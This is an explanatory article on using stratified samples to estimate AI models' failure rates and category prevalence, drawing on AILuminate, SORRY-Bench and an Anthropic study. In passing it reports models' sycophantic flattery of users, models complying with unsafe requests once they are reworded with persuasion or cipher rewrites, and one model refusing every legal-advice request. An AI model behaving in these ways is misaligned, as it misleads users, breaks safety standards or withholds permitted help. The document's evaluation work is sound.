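# Comparing categories and estimating prevalence with stratified samples of model outputs

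## Outputs, categories and populations

In stratified sampling, a researcher divides a population into non-overlapping groups (strata) and samples from each one separately. People who evaluate AI language models use it to estimate how often a model's outputs fail some standard, for example by giving dangerous instructions or inventing a legal citation. The riskiest topics are often rare in ordinary use, so evaluators frequently take the same number of outputs from every topic. Such a sample is useful for comparing topics, but its raw failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the model fails across all its use. The two rates are easy to confuse because both are percentages of outputs.

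### How an evaluation produces a failure rate

To evaluate a model's outputs, an evaluator chooses the population that the result will describe, draws prompts or logged conversations from it, obtains the outputs, and has a grader label each one as failing or passing. Logged conversations already contain the outputs, but with prompts the evaluator has to run the model to get them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. It uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the practical decisions about which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs.

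The grader may be a person or another language model (LLM-as-a-judge). Model graders are cheap but make mistakes, so the Network advises evaluators to check them against human judgements on a representative sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for two labels on each pair of prompt and response, one from an expensive "oracle", such as a human expert, and one from the model judge. It defines the failure rate by the oracle's label alone. The basic definitions are easier to follow if we assume for now that the grader is always right.

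*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, illustrates the procedure. MLCommons paid suppliers to write prompts meant to draw out hazardous responses. The official test set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, defamation and privacy. Software sends each prompt to the chatbot under test, and an ensemble of language models then uses the prompt and response to label whether the response violates the benchmark's standard. Human raters check a small part of this work. The chatbot's score is the percentage of responses labeled as violating, calculated both over all 12,000 prompts and for each hazard category.

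### The population and the unit

The target population is the full set of outputs that a claim is about, for example all assistant replies in one product in one month. Replies from another month or product form a different population, which may well have a different failure rate. The claim "the model fails 1% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population.

Careful evaluators define the population before they draw a sample. For *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, the sampling frame (the list from which the sample is drawn) is every user turn in the collected conversations. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a paper on automatically labelling grievances in written posts, describes a population of eligible sentences that the researchers froze and gave a version number before they scored any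 sentences. If the scoring tool helped determine which sentences were eligible, each revision of the tool would change the population, and two rates measured a month apart could differ for that reason alone.

The population is harder to define for benchmarks. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one number. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar questions, of which the benchmark's questions are one selection. A model's two estimates can be similar, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a somewhat different score. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark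 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Neither of these populations has to resemble a product's traffic. For example, MLCommons commissioned the prompts in *AILuminate* and took none from recorded user conversations, partly because user privacy would have made that almost impossible. The benchmark's percentages describe responses to prompts of the kind its suppliers wrote. It has no data on how often real users send such prompts.

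The evaluator also has to choose the unit of counting. If one of the twenty assistant replies in a conversation fails, the failure rate is 5% by reply and 100% by conversation. A product whose users hold long conversations can therefore have a low failure rate per reply and a high one per conversation, and both can be correct. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the Network recommends several trials per test item, but ten runs of one prompt yield ten outputs that still cover only one prompt. From here on, the unit is the single output.

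The unit that an evaluator draws can differ from the unit that they count. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, worked through this with the Polish census of 1931. The census office kept the records of 32 million people in bundles, one for each of 123,383 small districts, so it was practical to draw districts at random but not individuals. The quantity of interest was still an average over individuals, which one can estimate by dividing the estimated number of people with the attribute by the estimated number of people. An evaluator with chat logs can likewise draw whole conversations, then divide the number of failing replies by the number of all replies.

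### Shares and rates

Categories are the groups into which the evaluator divides the population before sampling, such as topics, types of risk or ranges of a grader's score. Each output in the population must fall into exactly one category.

That last condition requires a rule for assigning categories, and the rule affects what the results mean. *AILuminate* assigns the category by the prompt. If a response to a defamation prompt contains no defamation but helps someone commit a non-violent crime, it counts as a violation under defamation. So the benchmark's figure for defamation is the rate at which responses *to defamation prompts* violate the standard in any way, which is not quite the rate at which the model defames people.

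Suppose the population contains $N$ outputs, of which $N_k$ are in category $k$, and $F_k$ of those $N_k$ fail. One can then ask three different questions.

- How common is the category? The answer is the **category share**, $W_k = N_k / N$.
- How often does the model fail within the category? The answer is the **category failure rate**, $p_k = F_k / N_k$.
- How often does the model fail overall? The answer is the **overall failure rate**, $P$: all failures, in whatever category, divided by $N$.

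"Prevalence" can refer to either $W_k$, the prevalence of the category, or $P$, the prevalence of failure. The category failure rate $p_k$ is conditional on the category, so it does not measure how often the category occurs.

A line of arithmetic connects the three. Multiplying a category's share by its failure rate cancels $N_k$ and leaves $F_k / N$, the failures in that category as a fraction of *all* outputs. Adding these up over the categories gives every failure divided by every output:

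$$P = \sum_k W_k \, p_k$$

Shen and colleagues write the same identity in different notation. $P$ can also be defined without categories. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines what it calls the operational failure rate this way, giving each output the value 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes, then averaging over the whole dataset. Neyman had pointed out that the average of a yes-or-no attribute coded this way is the proportion of cases that have it, so the theory of sampling for averages applies unchanged to failure rates.

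The identity holds for any division of the population in which each member belongs to exactly one category, and it requires no assumptions about the model or its users. $P$ is an average of the category failure rates, weighted by the categories' shares of the population, so it lies between the lowest $p_k$ and the highest.

Shares and failure rates can change independently. If a filing deadline leads users to ask more tax questions, the share of the tax category rises. If the model also fails more often on tax questions than on other questions, on average, $P$ rises too, even though the failure rate has not risen in any category. A new version of the model may change the failure rates while the shares stay the same.

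### Drawing the sample

Few evaluators can grade a whole population of outputs, so they grade a sample and use it to estimate the rest. Official statisticians faced the same problem. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field from Statistics Canada, the case for sampling instead of taking a full census goes back at least to Kiaer in 1897, and sampling was widespread by the 1920s. Statisticians still disagreed about how to choose the sample. Some chose at random, while others used "purposive selection", picking groups so that the sample matched the country on known characteristics.

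The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani sampled the 1921 census by choosing 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on chosen characteristics would match the national ones. They found some of the resulting estimates unsatisfactory. Neyman showed that this method generally avoids systematic error only if the quantity being estimated has a straight-line relationship with the characteristics used for matching. When he plotted income against birth rate for the Italian districts, the line was far from straight. Random sampling within strata doesn't require this assumption. According to Statistics Canada's history, Neyman's 1934 paper laid the foundations of probability sampling. The modern theory of stratified sampling also starts with that paper.

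Three designs matter for model outputs, and a hypothetical product helps show how they differ. Its assistant writes 1,000,000 replies in one month. Of these, 90% are about everyday requests (category A), 8% are about health (B), 1.9% are about legal and financial advice (C), and 0.1% are about weapons (D). The evaluator can grade at most 1,600 replies.

In a **simple random sample**, the evaluator ignores the categories and gives every output in the population the same chance of selection. The fraction of failures in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of $P$, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many draws. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* uses this design as the baseline for judging more elaborate ones. The mix of topics varies by chance, but a sample of 1,600 from the invented product would contain on average 1,440 replies from A, 128 from B, about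 30 from C and fewer than two from D.

In a **proportional sample** the evaluator fixes that mix in advance by dividing the budget among the categories according to their shares and drawing at random within each. Here the categories get 1,440, 128, 30 and 2 outputs. Apart from rounding, every output still has the same chance of selection, so the fraction of failures still estimates $P$ directly, and the sample can no longer be short of health questions by chance. Arthur Bowley, the English statistician who set out the theory of stratified sampling in the 1920s, considered only this version. *RealCompanion* combines a sample of this kind, its "proportional stratum", with turns selected because they require the model to remember something. It computes every rate that describes the traffic from the proportional part alone.

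In an **equal-size sample** the evaluator draws the same number of outputs from every category, regardless of each category's share of the population. Neyman allowed for such designs when he dropped Bowley's restriction and let the sample from each stratum be any size. He wanted a more precise estimate for the whole population, which required more draws from strata that were large or internally varied. (Tchuprow had derived the same allocation in 1923, but statisticians discovered this only after Neyman's paper appeared.) Equal sizes instead let the evaluator examine every category equally closely. For instance, to test a model judge, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) drew 15 items from each of nine models for each score it was checking, so that strong and weak models would count equally in the test.

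In an equal-size sample, an output's chance of selection depends on how common its category is. With 400 replies from each category of the invented product, a reply in D has a two in five chance of entering the sample, while a reply in A has a one in 2,250 chance. The pooled rate, meaning all failures in the sample divided by all outputs in it, therefore does not generally estimate $P$, and an overall figure requires weights. The exception is when the categories are equally common, since equal sizes are then also proportional. Shen and colleagues roughly achieve this by dividing the range of a judge's confidence scores into bins that each hold about the same share of outputs.

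The table completes the invented example by adding a failure rate for each category. The number of failures in the sample is exactly what those rates imply; in a real sample of 400, it would vary around that value by chance.

| Category | Category share (W) | Category failure rate (p) | Outputs in equal-size sample | Failures in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday requests | 90% | 0.5% | 400 | 2 |
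| B: health | 8% | 2% | 400 | 8 |
| C: legal and financial advice | 1.9% | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| D: weapons | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 160 |

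## Comparing categories with equal-size samples

In the table's equal-size sample, 160 of the 400 weapons replies and 40 of the 400 replies giving legal or financial advice failed, so the estimated failure rates are 40% and 10%. Replies giving legal or financial advice are 19 times as common as weapons replies in the product's traffic, but that does not affect the comparison.

### The gap between two rates

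To estimate the failure rate of category $k$, the evaluator divides the number of failures in that category's sample, $f_k$, by the sample size, $n_k$. Every output in the category has the same chance of selection, $n_k/N_k$, so the estimate $\hat p_k = f_k/n_k$ averages out to $p_k$ over many draws. The estimate doesn't depend on the other categories' samples or on the category share $W_k$.

Since neither rate depends on the shares, neither does the difference between them. When the two samples are independent, its standard error is

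$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For weapons and legal advice this is $\sqrt{0.24/400 + 0.09/400}$, or 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, so the gap is 30 points, plus or minus 5.6.

That margin is right for a claim about how the model handles such requests in general, but slightly too wide for a claim about this month alone, because the sample contains 400 of the month's 1,000 weapons replies. Correcting for this reduces the margin to about 4.7 points.

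The formula is unreliable when there are few failures. Everyday requests had 2 failures and health had 8, a gap of 1.5 points with a margin of about 1.5, which looks borderline. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by calculating how likely such an uneven split would be if the two categories had the same failure rate. Each of the ten failures would then be about equally likely to fall in either category, like a coin toss, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is about 11%. Health questions may well fail four times as often as everyday ones, but this sample doesn't establish that.

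Exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals for the single rates are also wide, at roughly 0.1% to 1.8% for everyday requests and 0.9% to 3.9% for health. *Mind the GAP* (2026) uses the same type of interval, following an MLCommons protocol, to study whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse to carry them out with software tools.

### What other designs would measure

A simple random sample of 1,600 replies contains 1.6 weapons replies on average. It has about a 20% chance, $(1-0.001)^{1600}$, of containing none and about a 92% chance of containing three or fewer. The proportional sample contains two weapons replies, so its measured failure rate for weapons can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To collect 400 weapons replies by simple random sampling, the evaluator would have to grade about 400,000 replies.

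Both of these designs give more precise estimates for common categories. Having 1,440 everyday replies instead of 400 reduces the standard error of that category's rate by almost half. The equal-size sample lacks this precision but gives usable estimates for the rare categories.

Equal sample sizes are best for comparing two categories whose outputs are about equally variable. For a fixed total number of outputs, the standard error of the difference is smallest when $n_1/n_2 = \sigma_1/\sigma_2$, where $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. Equal samples are still nearly as good when the standard deviations differ moderately. For example, the best division of 800 outputs between legal advice and weapons is about 304 and 496, which lowers the margin of error only from the 5.6 points given by equal samples to 5.5.

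The gain is larger when one rate is close to zero. With 800 outputs to divide between everyday requests and weapons, equal groups give a margin of 4.9 points, while groups of about 100 and 700 give 3.9. If all six pairs of categories matter equally, the best sizes for a budget of 1,600 are about 110, 220, 480 and 780. (Allocation for estimating $P$ is a different problem, in which the shares matter again.)

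There are two reasons not to follow this rule too closely. The evaluator has to guess the failure rates before measuring them, perhaps from a small pilot sample. The rule also minimizes error in the *difference* between rates. Estimating their ratio requires more outputs from the low-rate categories, because the precision of a ratio depends mainly on the number of failures observed. A sample of 110 everyday replies would probably contain one failure or none. Equal sizes are a reasonable compromise when the evaluator doesn't yet know which comparison will matter.

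### How many outputs each category needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to be able to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 15%. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and 80% is a common target. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of outputs needed in each category is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

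The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here $n$ is $7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05^2$, or about 680. With the 400 outputs per category in the example, the power is about 57%, so the evaluator would miss a real gap of this size about 43% of the time.

The required sample size grows quickly as failures become rarer. By the same formula, telling a 0.5% failure rate from a 1% rate requires about 4,670 replies per category. The invented product generates only 1,000 weapons replies a month, so collecting that many would take almost five months.

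Finding no failures in a category can also be weak evidence that its failure rate is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds of the higher rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 prompts without a failure only multiply those odds by 0.77.

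### Two benchmarks with equal categories

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* to test whether models refuse unsafe requests. They sorted the prompts from ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found that the prompts were unevenly distributed, with about a third as many about self-harm as about fraud. They argued that failures in the neglected categories could be just as severe, and wrote new prompts until every category had ten, for 440 in total.

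The March 2025 version on the dataset's page, SORRY-Bench (2025), also has 44 categories of ten prompts each. Its maintainers removed the "Impersonation" category because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied with such requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) still gives the older count of 45 topics and 450 prompts, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page also lists 450 items.

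Ten prompts per category give broad coverage but very little power to detect differences between categories. If a model complies with none of the ten requests in one category, it must comply with at least five of the ten in another for an exact test to find a difference at the 5% level. A model that refuses all ten might still comply with up to 31% of similar requests, by the exact 95% interval. The benchmark can show which categories to examine further, but it can't reliably rank the 44 categories for a single model.

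*AILuminate* is much better suited to this because it has 1,000 prompts per hazard, which give it about a 92% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%. At that sample size, errors by the automated evaluator may matter more than sampling error. MLCommons considers them the largest source of uncertainty in the scores, and they could create a gap between hazards if the evaluator makes more mistakes on one than on the other.

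The benchmark has expanded, but its number of categories hasn't changed. MLCommons added French in version 1.1, released in February 2025 according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons also offers a draft benchmark on its website for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), which uses the same 12 hazards.

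Like *AILuminate*, SORRY-Bench reports a pooled rate alongside the category rates. Xie and colleagues divide the number of requests a model fulfils by 440. Because the categories are the same size, the result equals the plain average of the 44 category rates. The maintainers of SORRY-Bench invite users to ignore categories they consider permissible, such as legal advice, and doing so changes the same model's average. In MLCommons' top-level grade, each hazard counts for one twelfth. MLCommons intends that grade for nontechnical readers deciding whether to buy or release a system. It gives experts the hazard grades, partly because, as *AILuminate* notes, different deployments may face different hazards.

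### Several comparisons at once

Four categories make six pairs. If all four have the same failure rate, estimated with equal precision, and the evaluator tests each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is close to 20%. It would be $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%, if the tests were independent, but each category appears in three of the six pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated six comparisons among four models answering the same questions and got at least one false alarm in 19% of runs. Pairs of categories overlap in the same way as those pairs of models.

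The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes found that it lowered the false-alarm rate in his simulation to about 4%. For six tests the threshold becomes 0.83%, and the margin of error on the gap between weapons and legal advice widens from 5.6 points to 7.6. The correction changes no conclusion in the invented example, because five of the six pairs easily meet the stricter threshold and the sixth, everyday requests against health, had already failed without it. Holm's method applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences.

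The Bonferroni correction increases the required sample size. Telling 10% from 15% with 80% power takes about 1,050 outputs per category with the correction, instead of 680 without it. An evaluator who cares about only one pair can avoid this increase by specifying that pair before looking at the data. *Mind the GAP* corrected for 18 planned comparisons and labeled the rest exploratory.

Corrections become severe when there are many categories. SORRY-Bench's 44 categories form 946 pairs, and with ten prompts in each category, a difference would pass a Bonferroni test only if a model fulfilled every request in one category and none in the other. For screening on this scale, it may make more sense to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected fraction of flagged differences that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this, and *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses it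 for a family of tests on the biases of model judges. An evaluator can then retest the flagged categories on new prompts.

### Several outputs from one prompt or user

The standard error above assumes that outputs are independent, but outputs from the same prompt or user tend to fail together. The *design effect* measures the consequence as the variance of an estimate under the design used divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. If every prompt contributes $m$ outputs and any two outputs from one prompt have correlation $\rho$, the design effect is approximately $1 + (m-1)\rho$.

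Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their prompts in 20 ways, including as slang, in translation and in cipher. That makes 210 prompts per category, counting the originals, but they all come from the same ten requests. If results for versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 11, and the 210 prompts would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. More rewrites could not raise that number above 20. Xie and colleagues also report that 56 models complied with 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and child-related crimes, but averaging over models doesn't add requests, so each of those figures is still based on ten.

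In real evaluations the effect is often large. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual source for the corrected formulas. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements them, correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, with clusters of 8 to 24 questions, the ratio averaged between 1.4 and 2.1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

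If the evaluator draws individual replies at random from logged conversations and claims only to describe this month's replies, the original standard error needs no correction, even if the replies cluster. It is too small if the evaluator draws whole conversations or wants to generalize to other users and months.

In the second case, an equal-size sample has a particular weakness because it includes such a large fraction of the rare category. If every conversation about weapons contains ten replies and the sample includes two fifths of all weapons replies, each sampled reply is joined by an average of 3.6 others from its own conversation. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect for that category is 2.8, and the margin on the 30-point gap grows from 5.6 points to 8.6. Among everyday requests, the evaluator draws one reply in 2,250, so the sample will hardly ever include two replies from the same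 conversation.

A common remedy is to resample whole clusters. The evaluator draws prompts or users at random with replacement, keeps all the outputs of each one drawn, recalculates the gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of these gaps gives the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions because several paraphrases of one question aren't independent. The method also accounts for the correlation between the two rates when the same users appear in both categories. A cruder check is to keep only one output per cluster. *Mind the GAP* kept one of its three runs per configuration, and 13 of the 16 differences that had survived correction remained significant.

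### When the gap comes from the prompts

A precisely estimated gap between two categories may still be due more to the prompts than to how the model handles the topics. In the invented product, some people who ask about weapons may be trying to get around the safeguards, while few people who ask about tax are. The 40% and 10% would then accurately describe what happened to each kind of request, but they wouldn't show that the model handles weapons less carefully than tax. It would be fairer to compare requests of similar difficulty.

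Wording alone can greatly change how often a model fulfills requests. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the basic requests and about 95% after they were rewritten with a persuasion technique called misrepresentation. If one category had contained more persuasive prompts than another, wording could have caused most of the difference between them. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues phrased all the basic prompts as instructions and applied the same 20 rewrites to every category. MLCommons had each of its three suppliers spread their prompts evenly over the hazards and over two types of user, naive and knowledgeable. These measures balance style, but they can't guarantee that a typical request about defamation is as hard to handle as a typical request about privacy.

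MLCommons also adjusts for difficulty when it assigns grades. The top grade requires that at most 0.1% of responses violate the standard. The other grades for a hazard depend on the chatbot's violation rate divided by a reference system's rate on the same hazard. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models among those that are small and relatively open, and uses the worse of their two scores. Suppose a chatbot violates the standard on 2% of defamation prompts, where the reference rate is 1%, and on 4% of privacy prompts, where it is 10%. It would get "Fair" for defamation and "Very Good" for privacy, although it fails twice as often on privacy. The grades measure how the chatbot compares with similar systems on those prompts, rather than how often it fails. They also depend on the reference models' weaknesses. If both models are unusually bad at privacy, an ordinary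 chatbot will look good at it.

Even with equally difficult prompts, a failure may mean different things in two categories. Under *AILuminate*'s standard, a response about violent crime fails if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime, while a response giving medical or financial advice fails if it lacks a disclaimer. Developers also have different policies. Xie and colleagues found that most models answered requests for legal advice, but Gemini-1.5-Flash refused all of them. The high rate in that category is therefore not an unavoidable result of the prompts, and probably reflects what most developers have decided to allow. Whether those answers count as failures depends on the evaluator's standard, so a larger sample won't resolve the question.

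## Why the pooled rate is not the prevalence

The equal-size sample in the invented example contains 210 failures among 1,600 graded replies, so its pooled rate is 13.1%. The product's overall failure rate is 0.84%, or 8,400 of the month's 1,000,000 replies. Applying the pooled rate to the whole month would give an estimate of about 131,000 failures.

The sampling and grading were correct, and all four category failure rates are exactly right. The error comes from adding the four results together and treating the pooled rate as the prevalence.

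### The argument

1. In an equal-size sample, the evaluator sets every category to $1/K$ of the sample, where $K$ is the number of categories.
2. The sample therefore has the same composition whatever the category shares are, so its composition carries no information about them.
3. The pooled rate is the average of the category failure rates, with a weight of $1/K$ for each.
4. The overall failure rate is the average of the same rates, with the category shares as weights.
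5. So the pooled rate estimates the overall failure rate only if these two averages happen to be equal, and the sample alone can't show whether they are.

Step 2 is easy to forget once the sample is just a file of 1,600 graded replies. A quarter of those replies are about weapons only because the evaluator chose to draw 400 of them. The evaluator would have drawn 400 even if half of the product's traffic had been about weapons.

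Step 3 is a line of algebra. With $n$ outputs from each category,

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_k f_k}{Kn} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat p_k$$

In the example, the pooled rate is (0.5% + 2% + 10% + 40%) / 4, or 13.1%. Weighting the same four rates by category share gives 0.45% + 0.16% + 0.19% + 0.04%, or 0.84%. Weapons replies have a weight of 25% in the pooled rate but only 0.1% in the weighted average.

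A confidence interval does not reveal this. The 95% interval for the pooled rate runs from about 11.7% to 14.6%, far above 0.84%. Sampling ten times as many outputs per category would make the interval less than a third as wide, but it would still be centered on about 13.1%.

### Two populations that give the same sample

The sample alone can't determine the prevalence, because a second product could have the same four categories and the same failure rate in each, but with the category shares in reverse order.

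| Category | Failure rate (p) | Share in first product | Share in second product | Expected failures in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday requests | 0.5% | 90% | 0.1% | 2 |
| B: health | 2% | 8% | 1.9% | 8 |
| C: legal and financial advice | 10% | 1.9% | 8% | 40 |
| D: weapons | 40% | 0.1% | 90% | 160 |
| **Overall failure rate (P)** | | **0.84%** | **36.8%** | |

An equal-size sample from either product is expected to contain 210 failures, a pooled rate of 13.1%. If the evaluator draws with replacement, every possible sample has the same probability under both products. (Without replacement, the chance variation differs slightly, because 400 replies are two fifths of a category of 1,000 but a tiny part of a category of 900,000. The difference is too small to detect from one sample.) Yet the second product fails 44 times as often as the first, so no calculation that uses only the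 graded sample can give the right prevalence for both.

Statisticians say that a quantity like $P$ is *not identified* by such data, meaning that different values of $P$ are compatible with the same distribution of results. This is a worse problem than imprecision because a larger sample doesn't fix it. Even an evaluator who knew all four category failure rates exactly couldn't tell the two products apart.

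$P$ is a weighted average of the category rates, so it must lie between 0.5% and 40%. Any outside knowledge about the shares narrows this range. For example, if the evaluator knows only that weapons replies are at most 1% of traffic, then $P$ can't exceed 10.3%, which is below the pooled rate. $P$ would reach 10.3% if weapons replies were 1% of traffic and all the other replies were legal and financial advice.

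When the categories have similar rates, the range of those rates may be all that anyone needs. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* estimates how often sentences in Facebook posts express grievance or related themes such as threat and desperation. The researchers drew 1,500 sentences at random within five languages, with 400 each in English and Italian, 300 in French, and 200 each in German and Dutch. They found such a theme in 12.9% of the sentences and present this as the base rate. Strictly, it is a pooled rate that depends on how many sentences they drew from each language. But the rates ran only from 9.5% in Dutch to 15.5% in English, so, apart from sampling error, the overall rate for the five languages must lie in that range whatever each language's share of the sentences. Equal numbers from each language would have given a pooled rate of 12.5%.

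### Which way the pooled rate errs

The gap between the two averages has a simple formula. Write $\bar p$ for the plain average of the category failure rates, which is what the pooled rate of an equal-size sample estimates. The shares add up to 1, so the average share is $1/K$. The covariance of share and failure rate across the categories is the average of their products minus the product of their averages:

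$$\text{Cov}(W,p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k W_k p_k - \frac{1}{K}\,\bar p = \frac{P - \bar p}{K}$$

Rearranging gives the bias of the pooled rate as an estimate of $P$:

$$\bar p - P = -K\,\text{Cov}(W,p)$$

In the example the covariance is −0.0307, and multiplying by −4 gives 0.123, the 12.3 points between 13.1% and 0.84%. (The covariance here divides by $K$. Many software functions divide by $K-1$ instead, which would make the result a third too large in this case.)

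The pooled rate is too high when the model tends to fail more often in rare categories, because the covariance between share and failure rate is then negative. This is probably common in safety testing, since evaluators include categories such as weapons for their danger and most users never ask about them. The correlation doesn't have to be strong for the error to be large. In the example it is only −0.51, but the pooled rate is almost 16 times the prevalence because the shares and the failure rates both vary so much.

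The pooled rate is too low when common categories fail more often than the plain average, as they do for the second product in the table. Imagine a legal assistant with the same four failure rates, where 80% of replies are legal and financial advice, 15% are everyday requests, 4.9% are about health and 0.1% are about weapons. Its main category fails 20 times as often as everyday requests, but the pooled rate of 13.1% is too high, since $P$ is 8.2%. The 40% failure rate for weapons raises the plain average above the 10% for legal advice, although very few replies are about weapons.

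The two averages agree if every category has the same share or every category has the same failure rate. They can also agree by coincidence. With shares of 45%, 20%, 5% and 30% for categories A to D, $P$ is 13.1%, exactly the plain average. The evaluator can't assume from this that they will agree next month, when the shares may be different.

### Rate, share and contribution

The pooled rate is also misleading about where failures come from. A category's **contribution** is the fraction of all failures in the population that occur in it, $W_k p_k / P$. A category with a low failure rate can contribute the most failures if its share of the population is large.

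| Category | Failure rate | Failures in the month | Contribution | Fraction of failures in the equal-size sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday requests | 0.5% | 4,500 | 54% | 1% |
| B: health | 2% | 1,600 | 19% | 4% |
| C: legal and financial advice | 10% | 1,900 | 23% | 19% |
| D: weapons | 40% | 400 | 5% | 76% |

More than half of the month's failures occur in everyday requests, the category with the lowest failure rate. In the equal-size sample, that category has 2 failures out of 210.

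A developer who uses the pooled rate to track progress can misjudge which fixes prevent the most failures. Halving the failure rate for weapons would lower the pooled rate from 13.1% to 8.1% but prevent only 200 of the month's 8,400 failures. Halving the rate for everyday requests would prevent 2,250 and leave the pooled rate at 13.1%. A dangerous answer about weapons can do far more harm than a poor recipe, so the developer may still want to fix weapons first, but that is a reason to look at the weapons rate itself rather than the pooled rate.

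### A random sample of guidance conversations

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports a failure rate for a whole population and rates and shares for some of its categories, so we can use real data to calculate contributions to the overall rate. The failure is sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with users or praises them when it should challenge them, such as by telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them based on only one side of the story.

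Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sorted these conversations into nine domains, using the most prominent topic when a conversation covered several. An automatic grader judged whether Claude had been sycophantic based on whether it was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

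Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The largest domains were health and wellness (27% of the conversations), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), ThePrint's news article on the study, reports that spirituality made up less than 5% and that there were three times as many conversations about relationships as about spirituality, so spirituality's share was about 4%.

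Relationships therefore account for 12% × 25%, or 3 percentage points, of the 9% overall rate. That is about a third of all sycophantic conversations, or between 30% and 38% allowing for rounding in the published figures. Spirituality accounts for about 4% × 38%, or 1.5 percentage points, which is about a sixth. Although spirituality has the higher rate, about 1,100 sycophantic conversations were about relationships and about 600 were about spirituality. The other seven domains must average about 5% for the overall rate to be 9%.

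Anthropic used this kind of reasoning to decide what to fix. It focused its training on relationships because that domain had the most sycophantic conversations in absolute terms. According to ThePrint, the company hopes to extend the work to spirituality later.

The study could support that decision because its sample was random, so each domain appeared roughly as often as it does among people seeking guidance. If the researchers had instead drawn 400 conversations from each of the nine domains, they would have found about 152 sycophantic conversations on spirituality and 100 on relationships. Both rates would have been accurate, but the counts would have made spirituality look like the bigger source of sycophancy. Relationships actually produce about twice as much, but the researchers couldn't have learned this from the 3,600 conversations alone, because a sample with equal numbers from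 each domain doesn't show how common each domain is.

The pooled rate might have looked plausible too. Anthropic's text doesn't give rates for the other seven domains, but if their unweighted average is also about 5%, the pooled rate would be about 11%, close to the true 9%. The gap is small partly because relationships made up 12% of the conversations, close to their one-ninth share of an equal-size sample. So an equal-size sample can get the overall rate nearly right and still get the order of the categories' contributions wrong.

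Random sampling worked here because the grader was a language model and could label tens of thousands of conversations. About 1,500 of those were on spirituality, enough to estimate the rate among them to within about 2.5 points. If human graders could have labeled only 1,600 conversations, a random sample would have included about 64 on spirituality, and the estimate would have had a margin of about 12 points.

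The 9% describes only people who use Claude, and it depends on a grader that Anthropic says may miscategorize conversations. The researchers checked a small subset of the grader's results by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read. If the filter for unique users kept one conversation per person, someone who asks for advice every day counts the same as someone who asked once, so the rate over all guidance conversations could be higher or lower than 9%. The study also includes a stress test on conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, but that test doesn't measure ordinary use.

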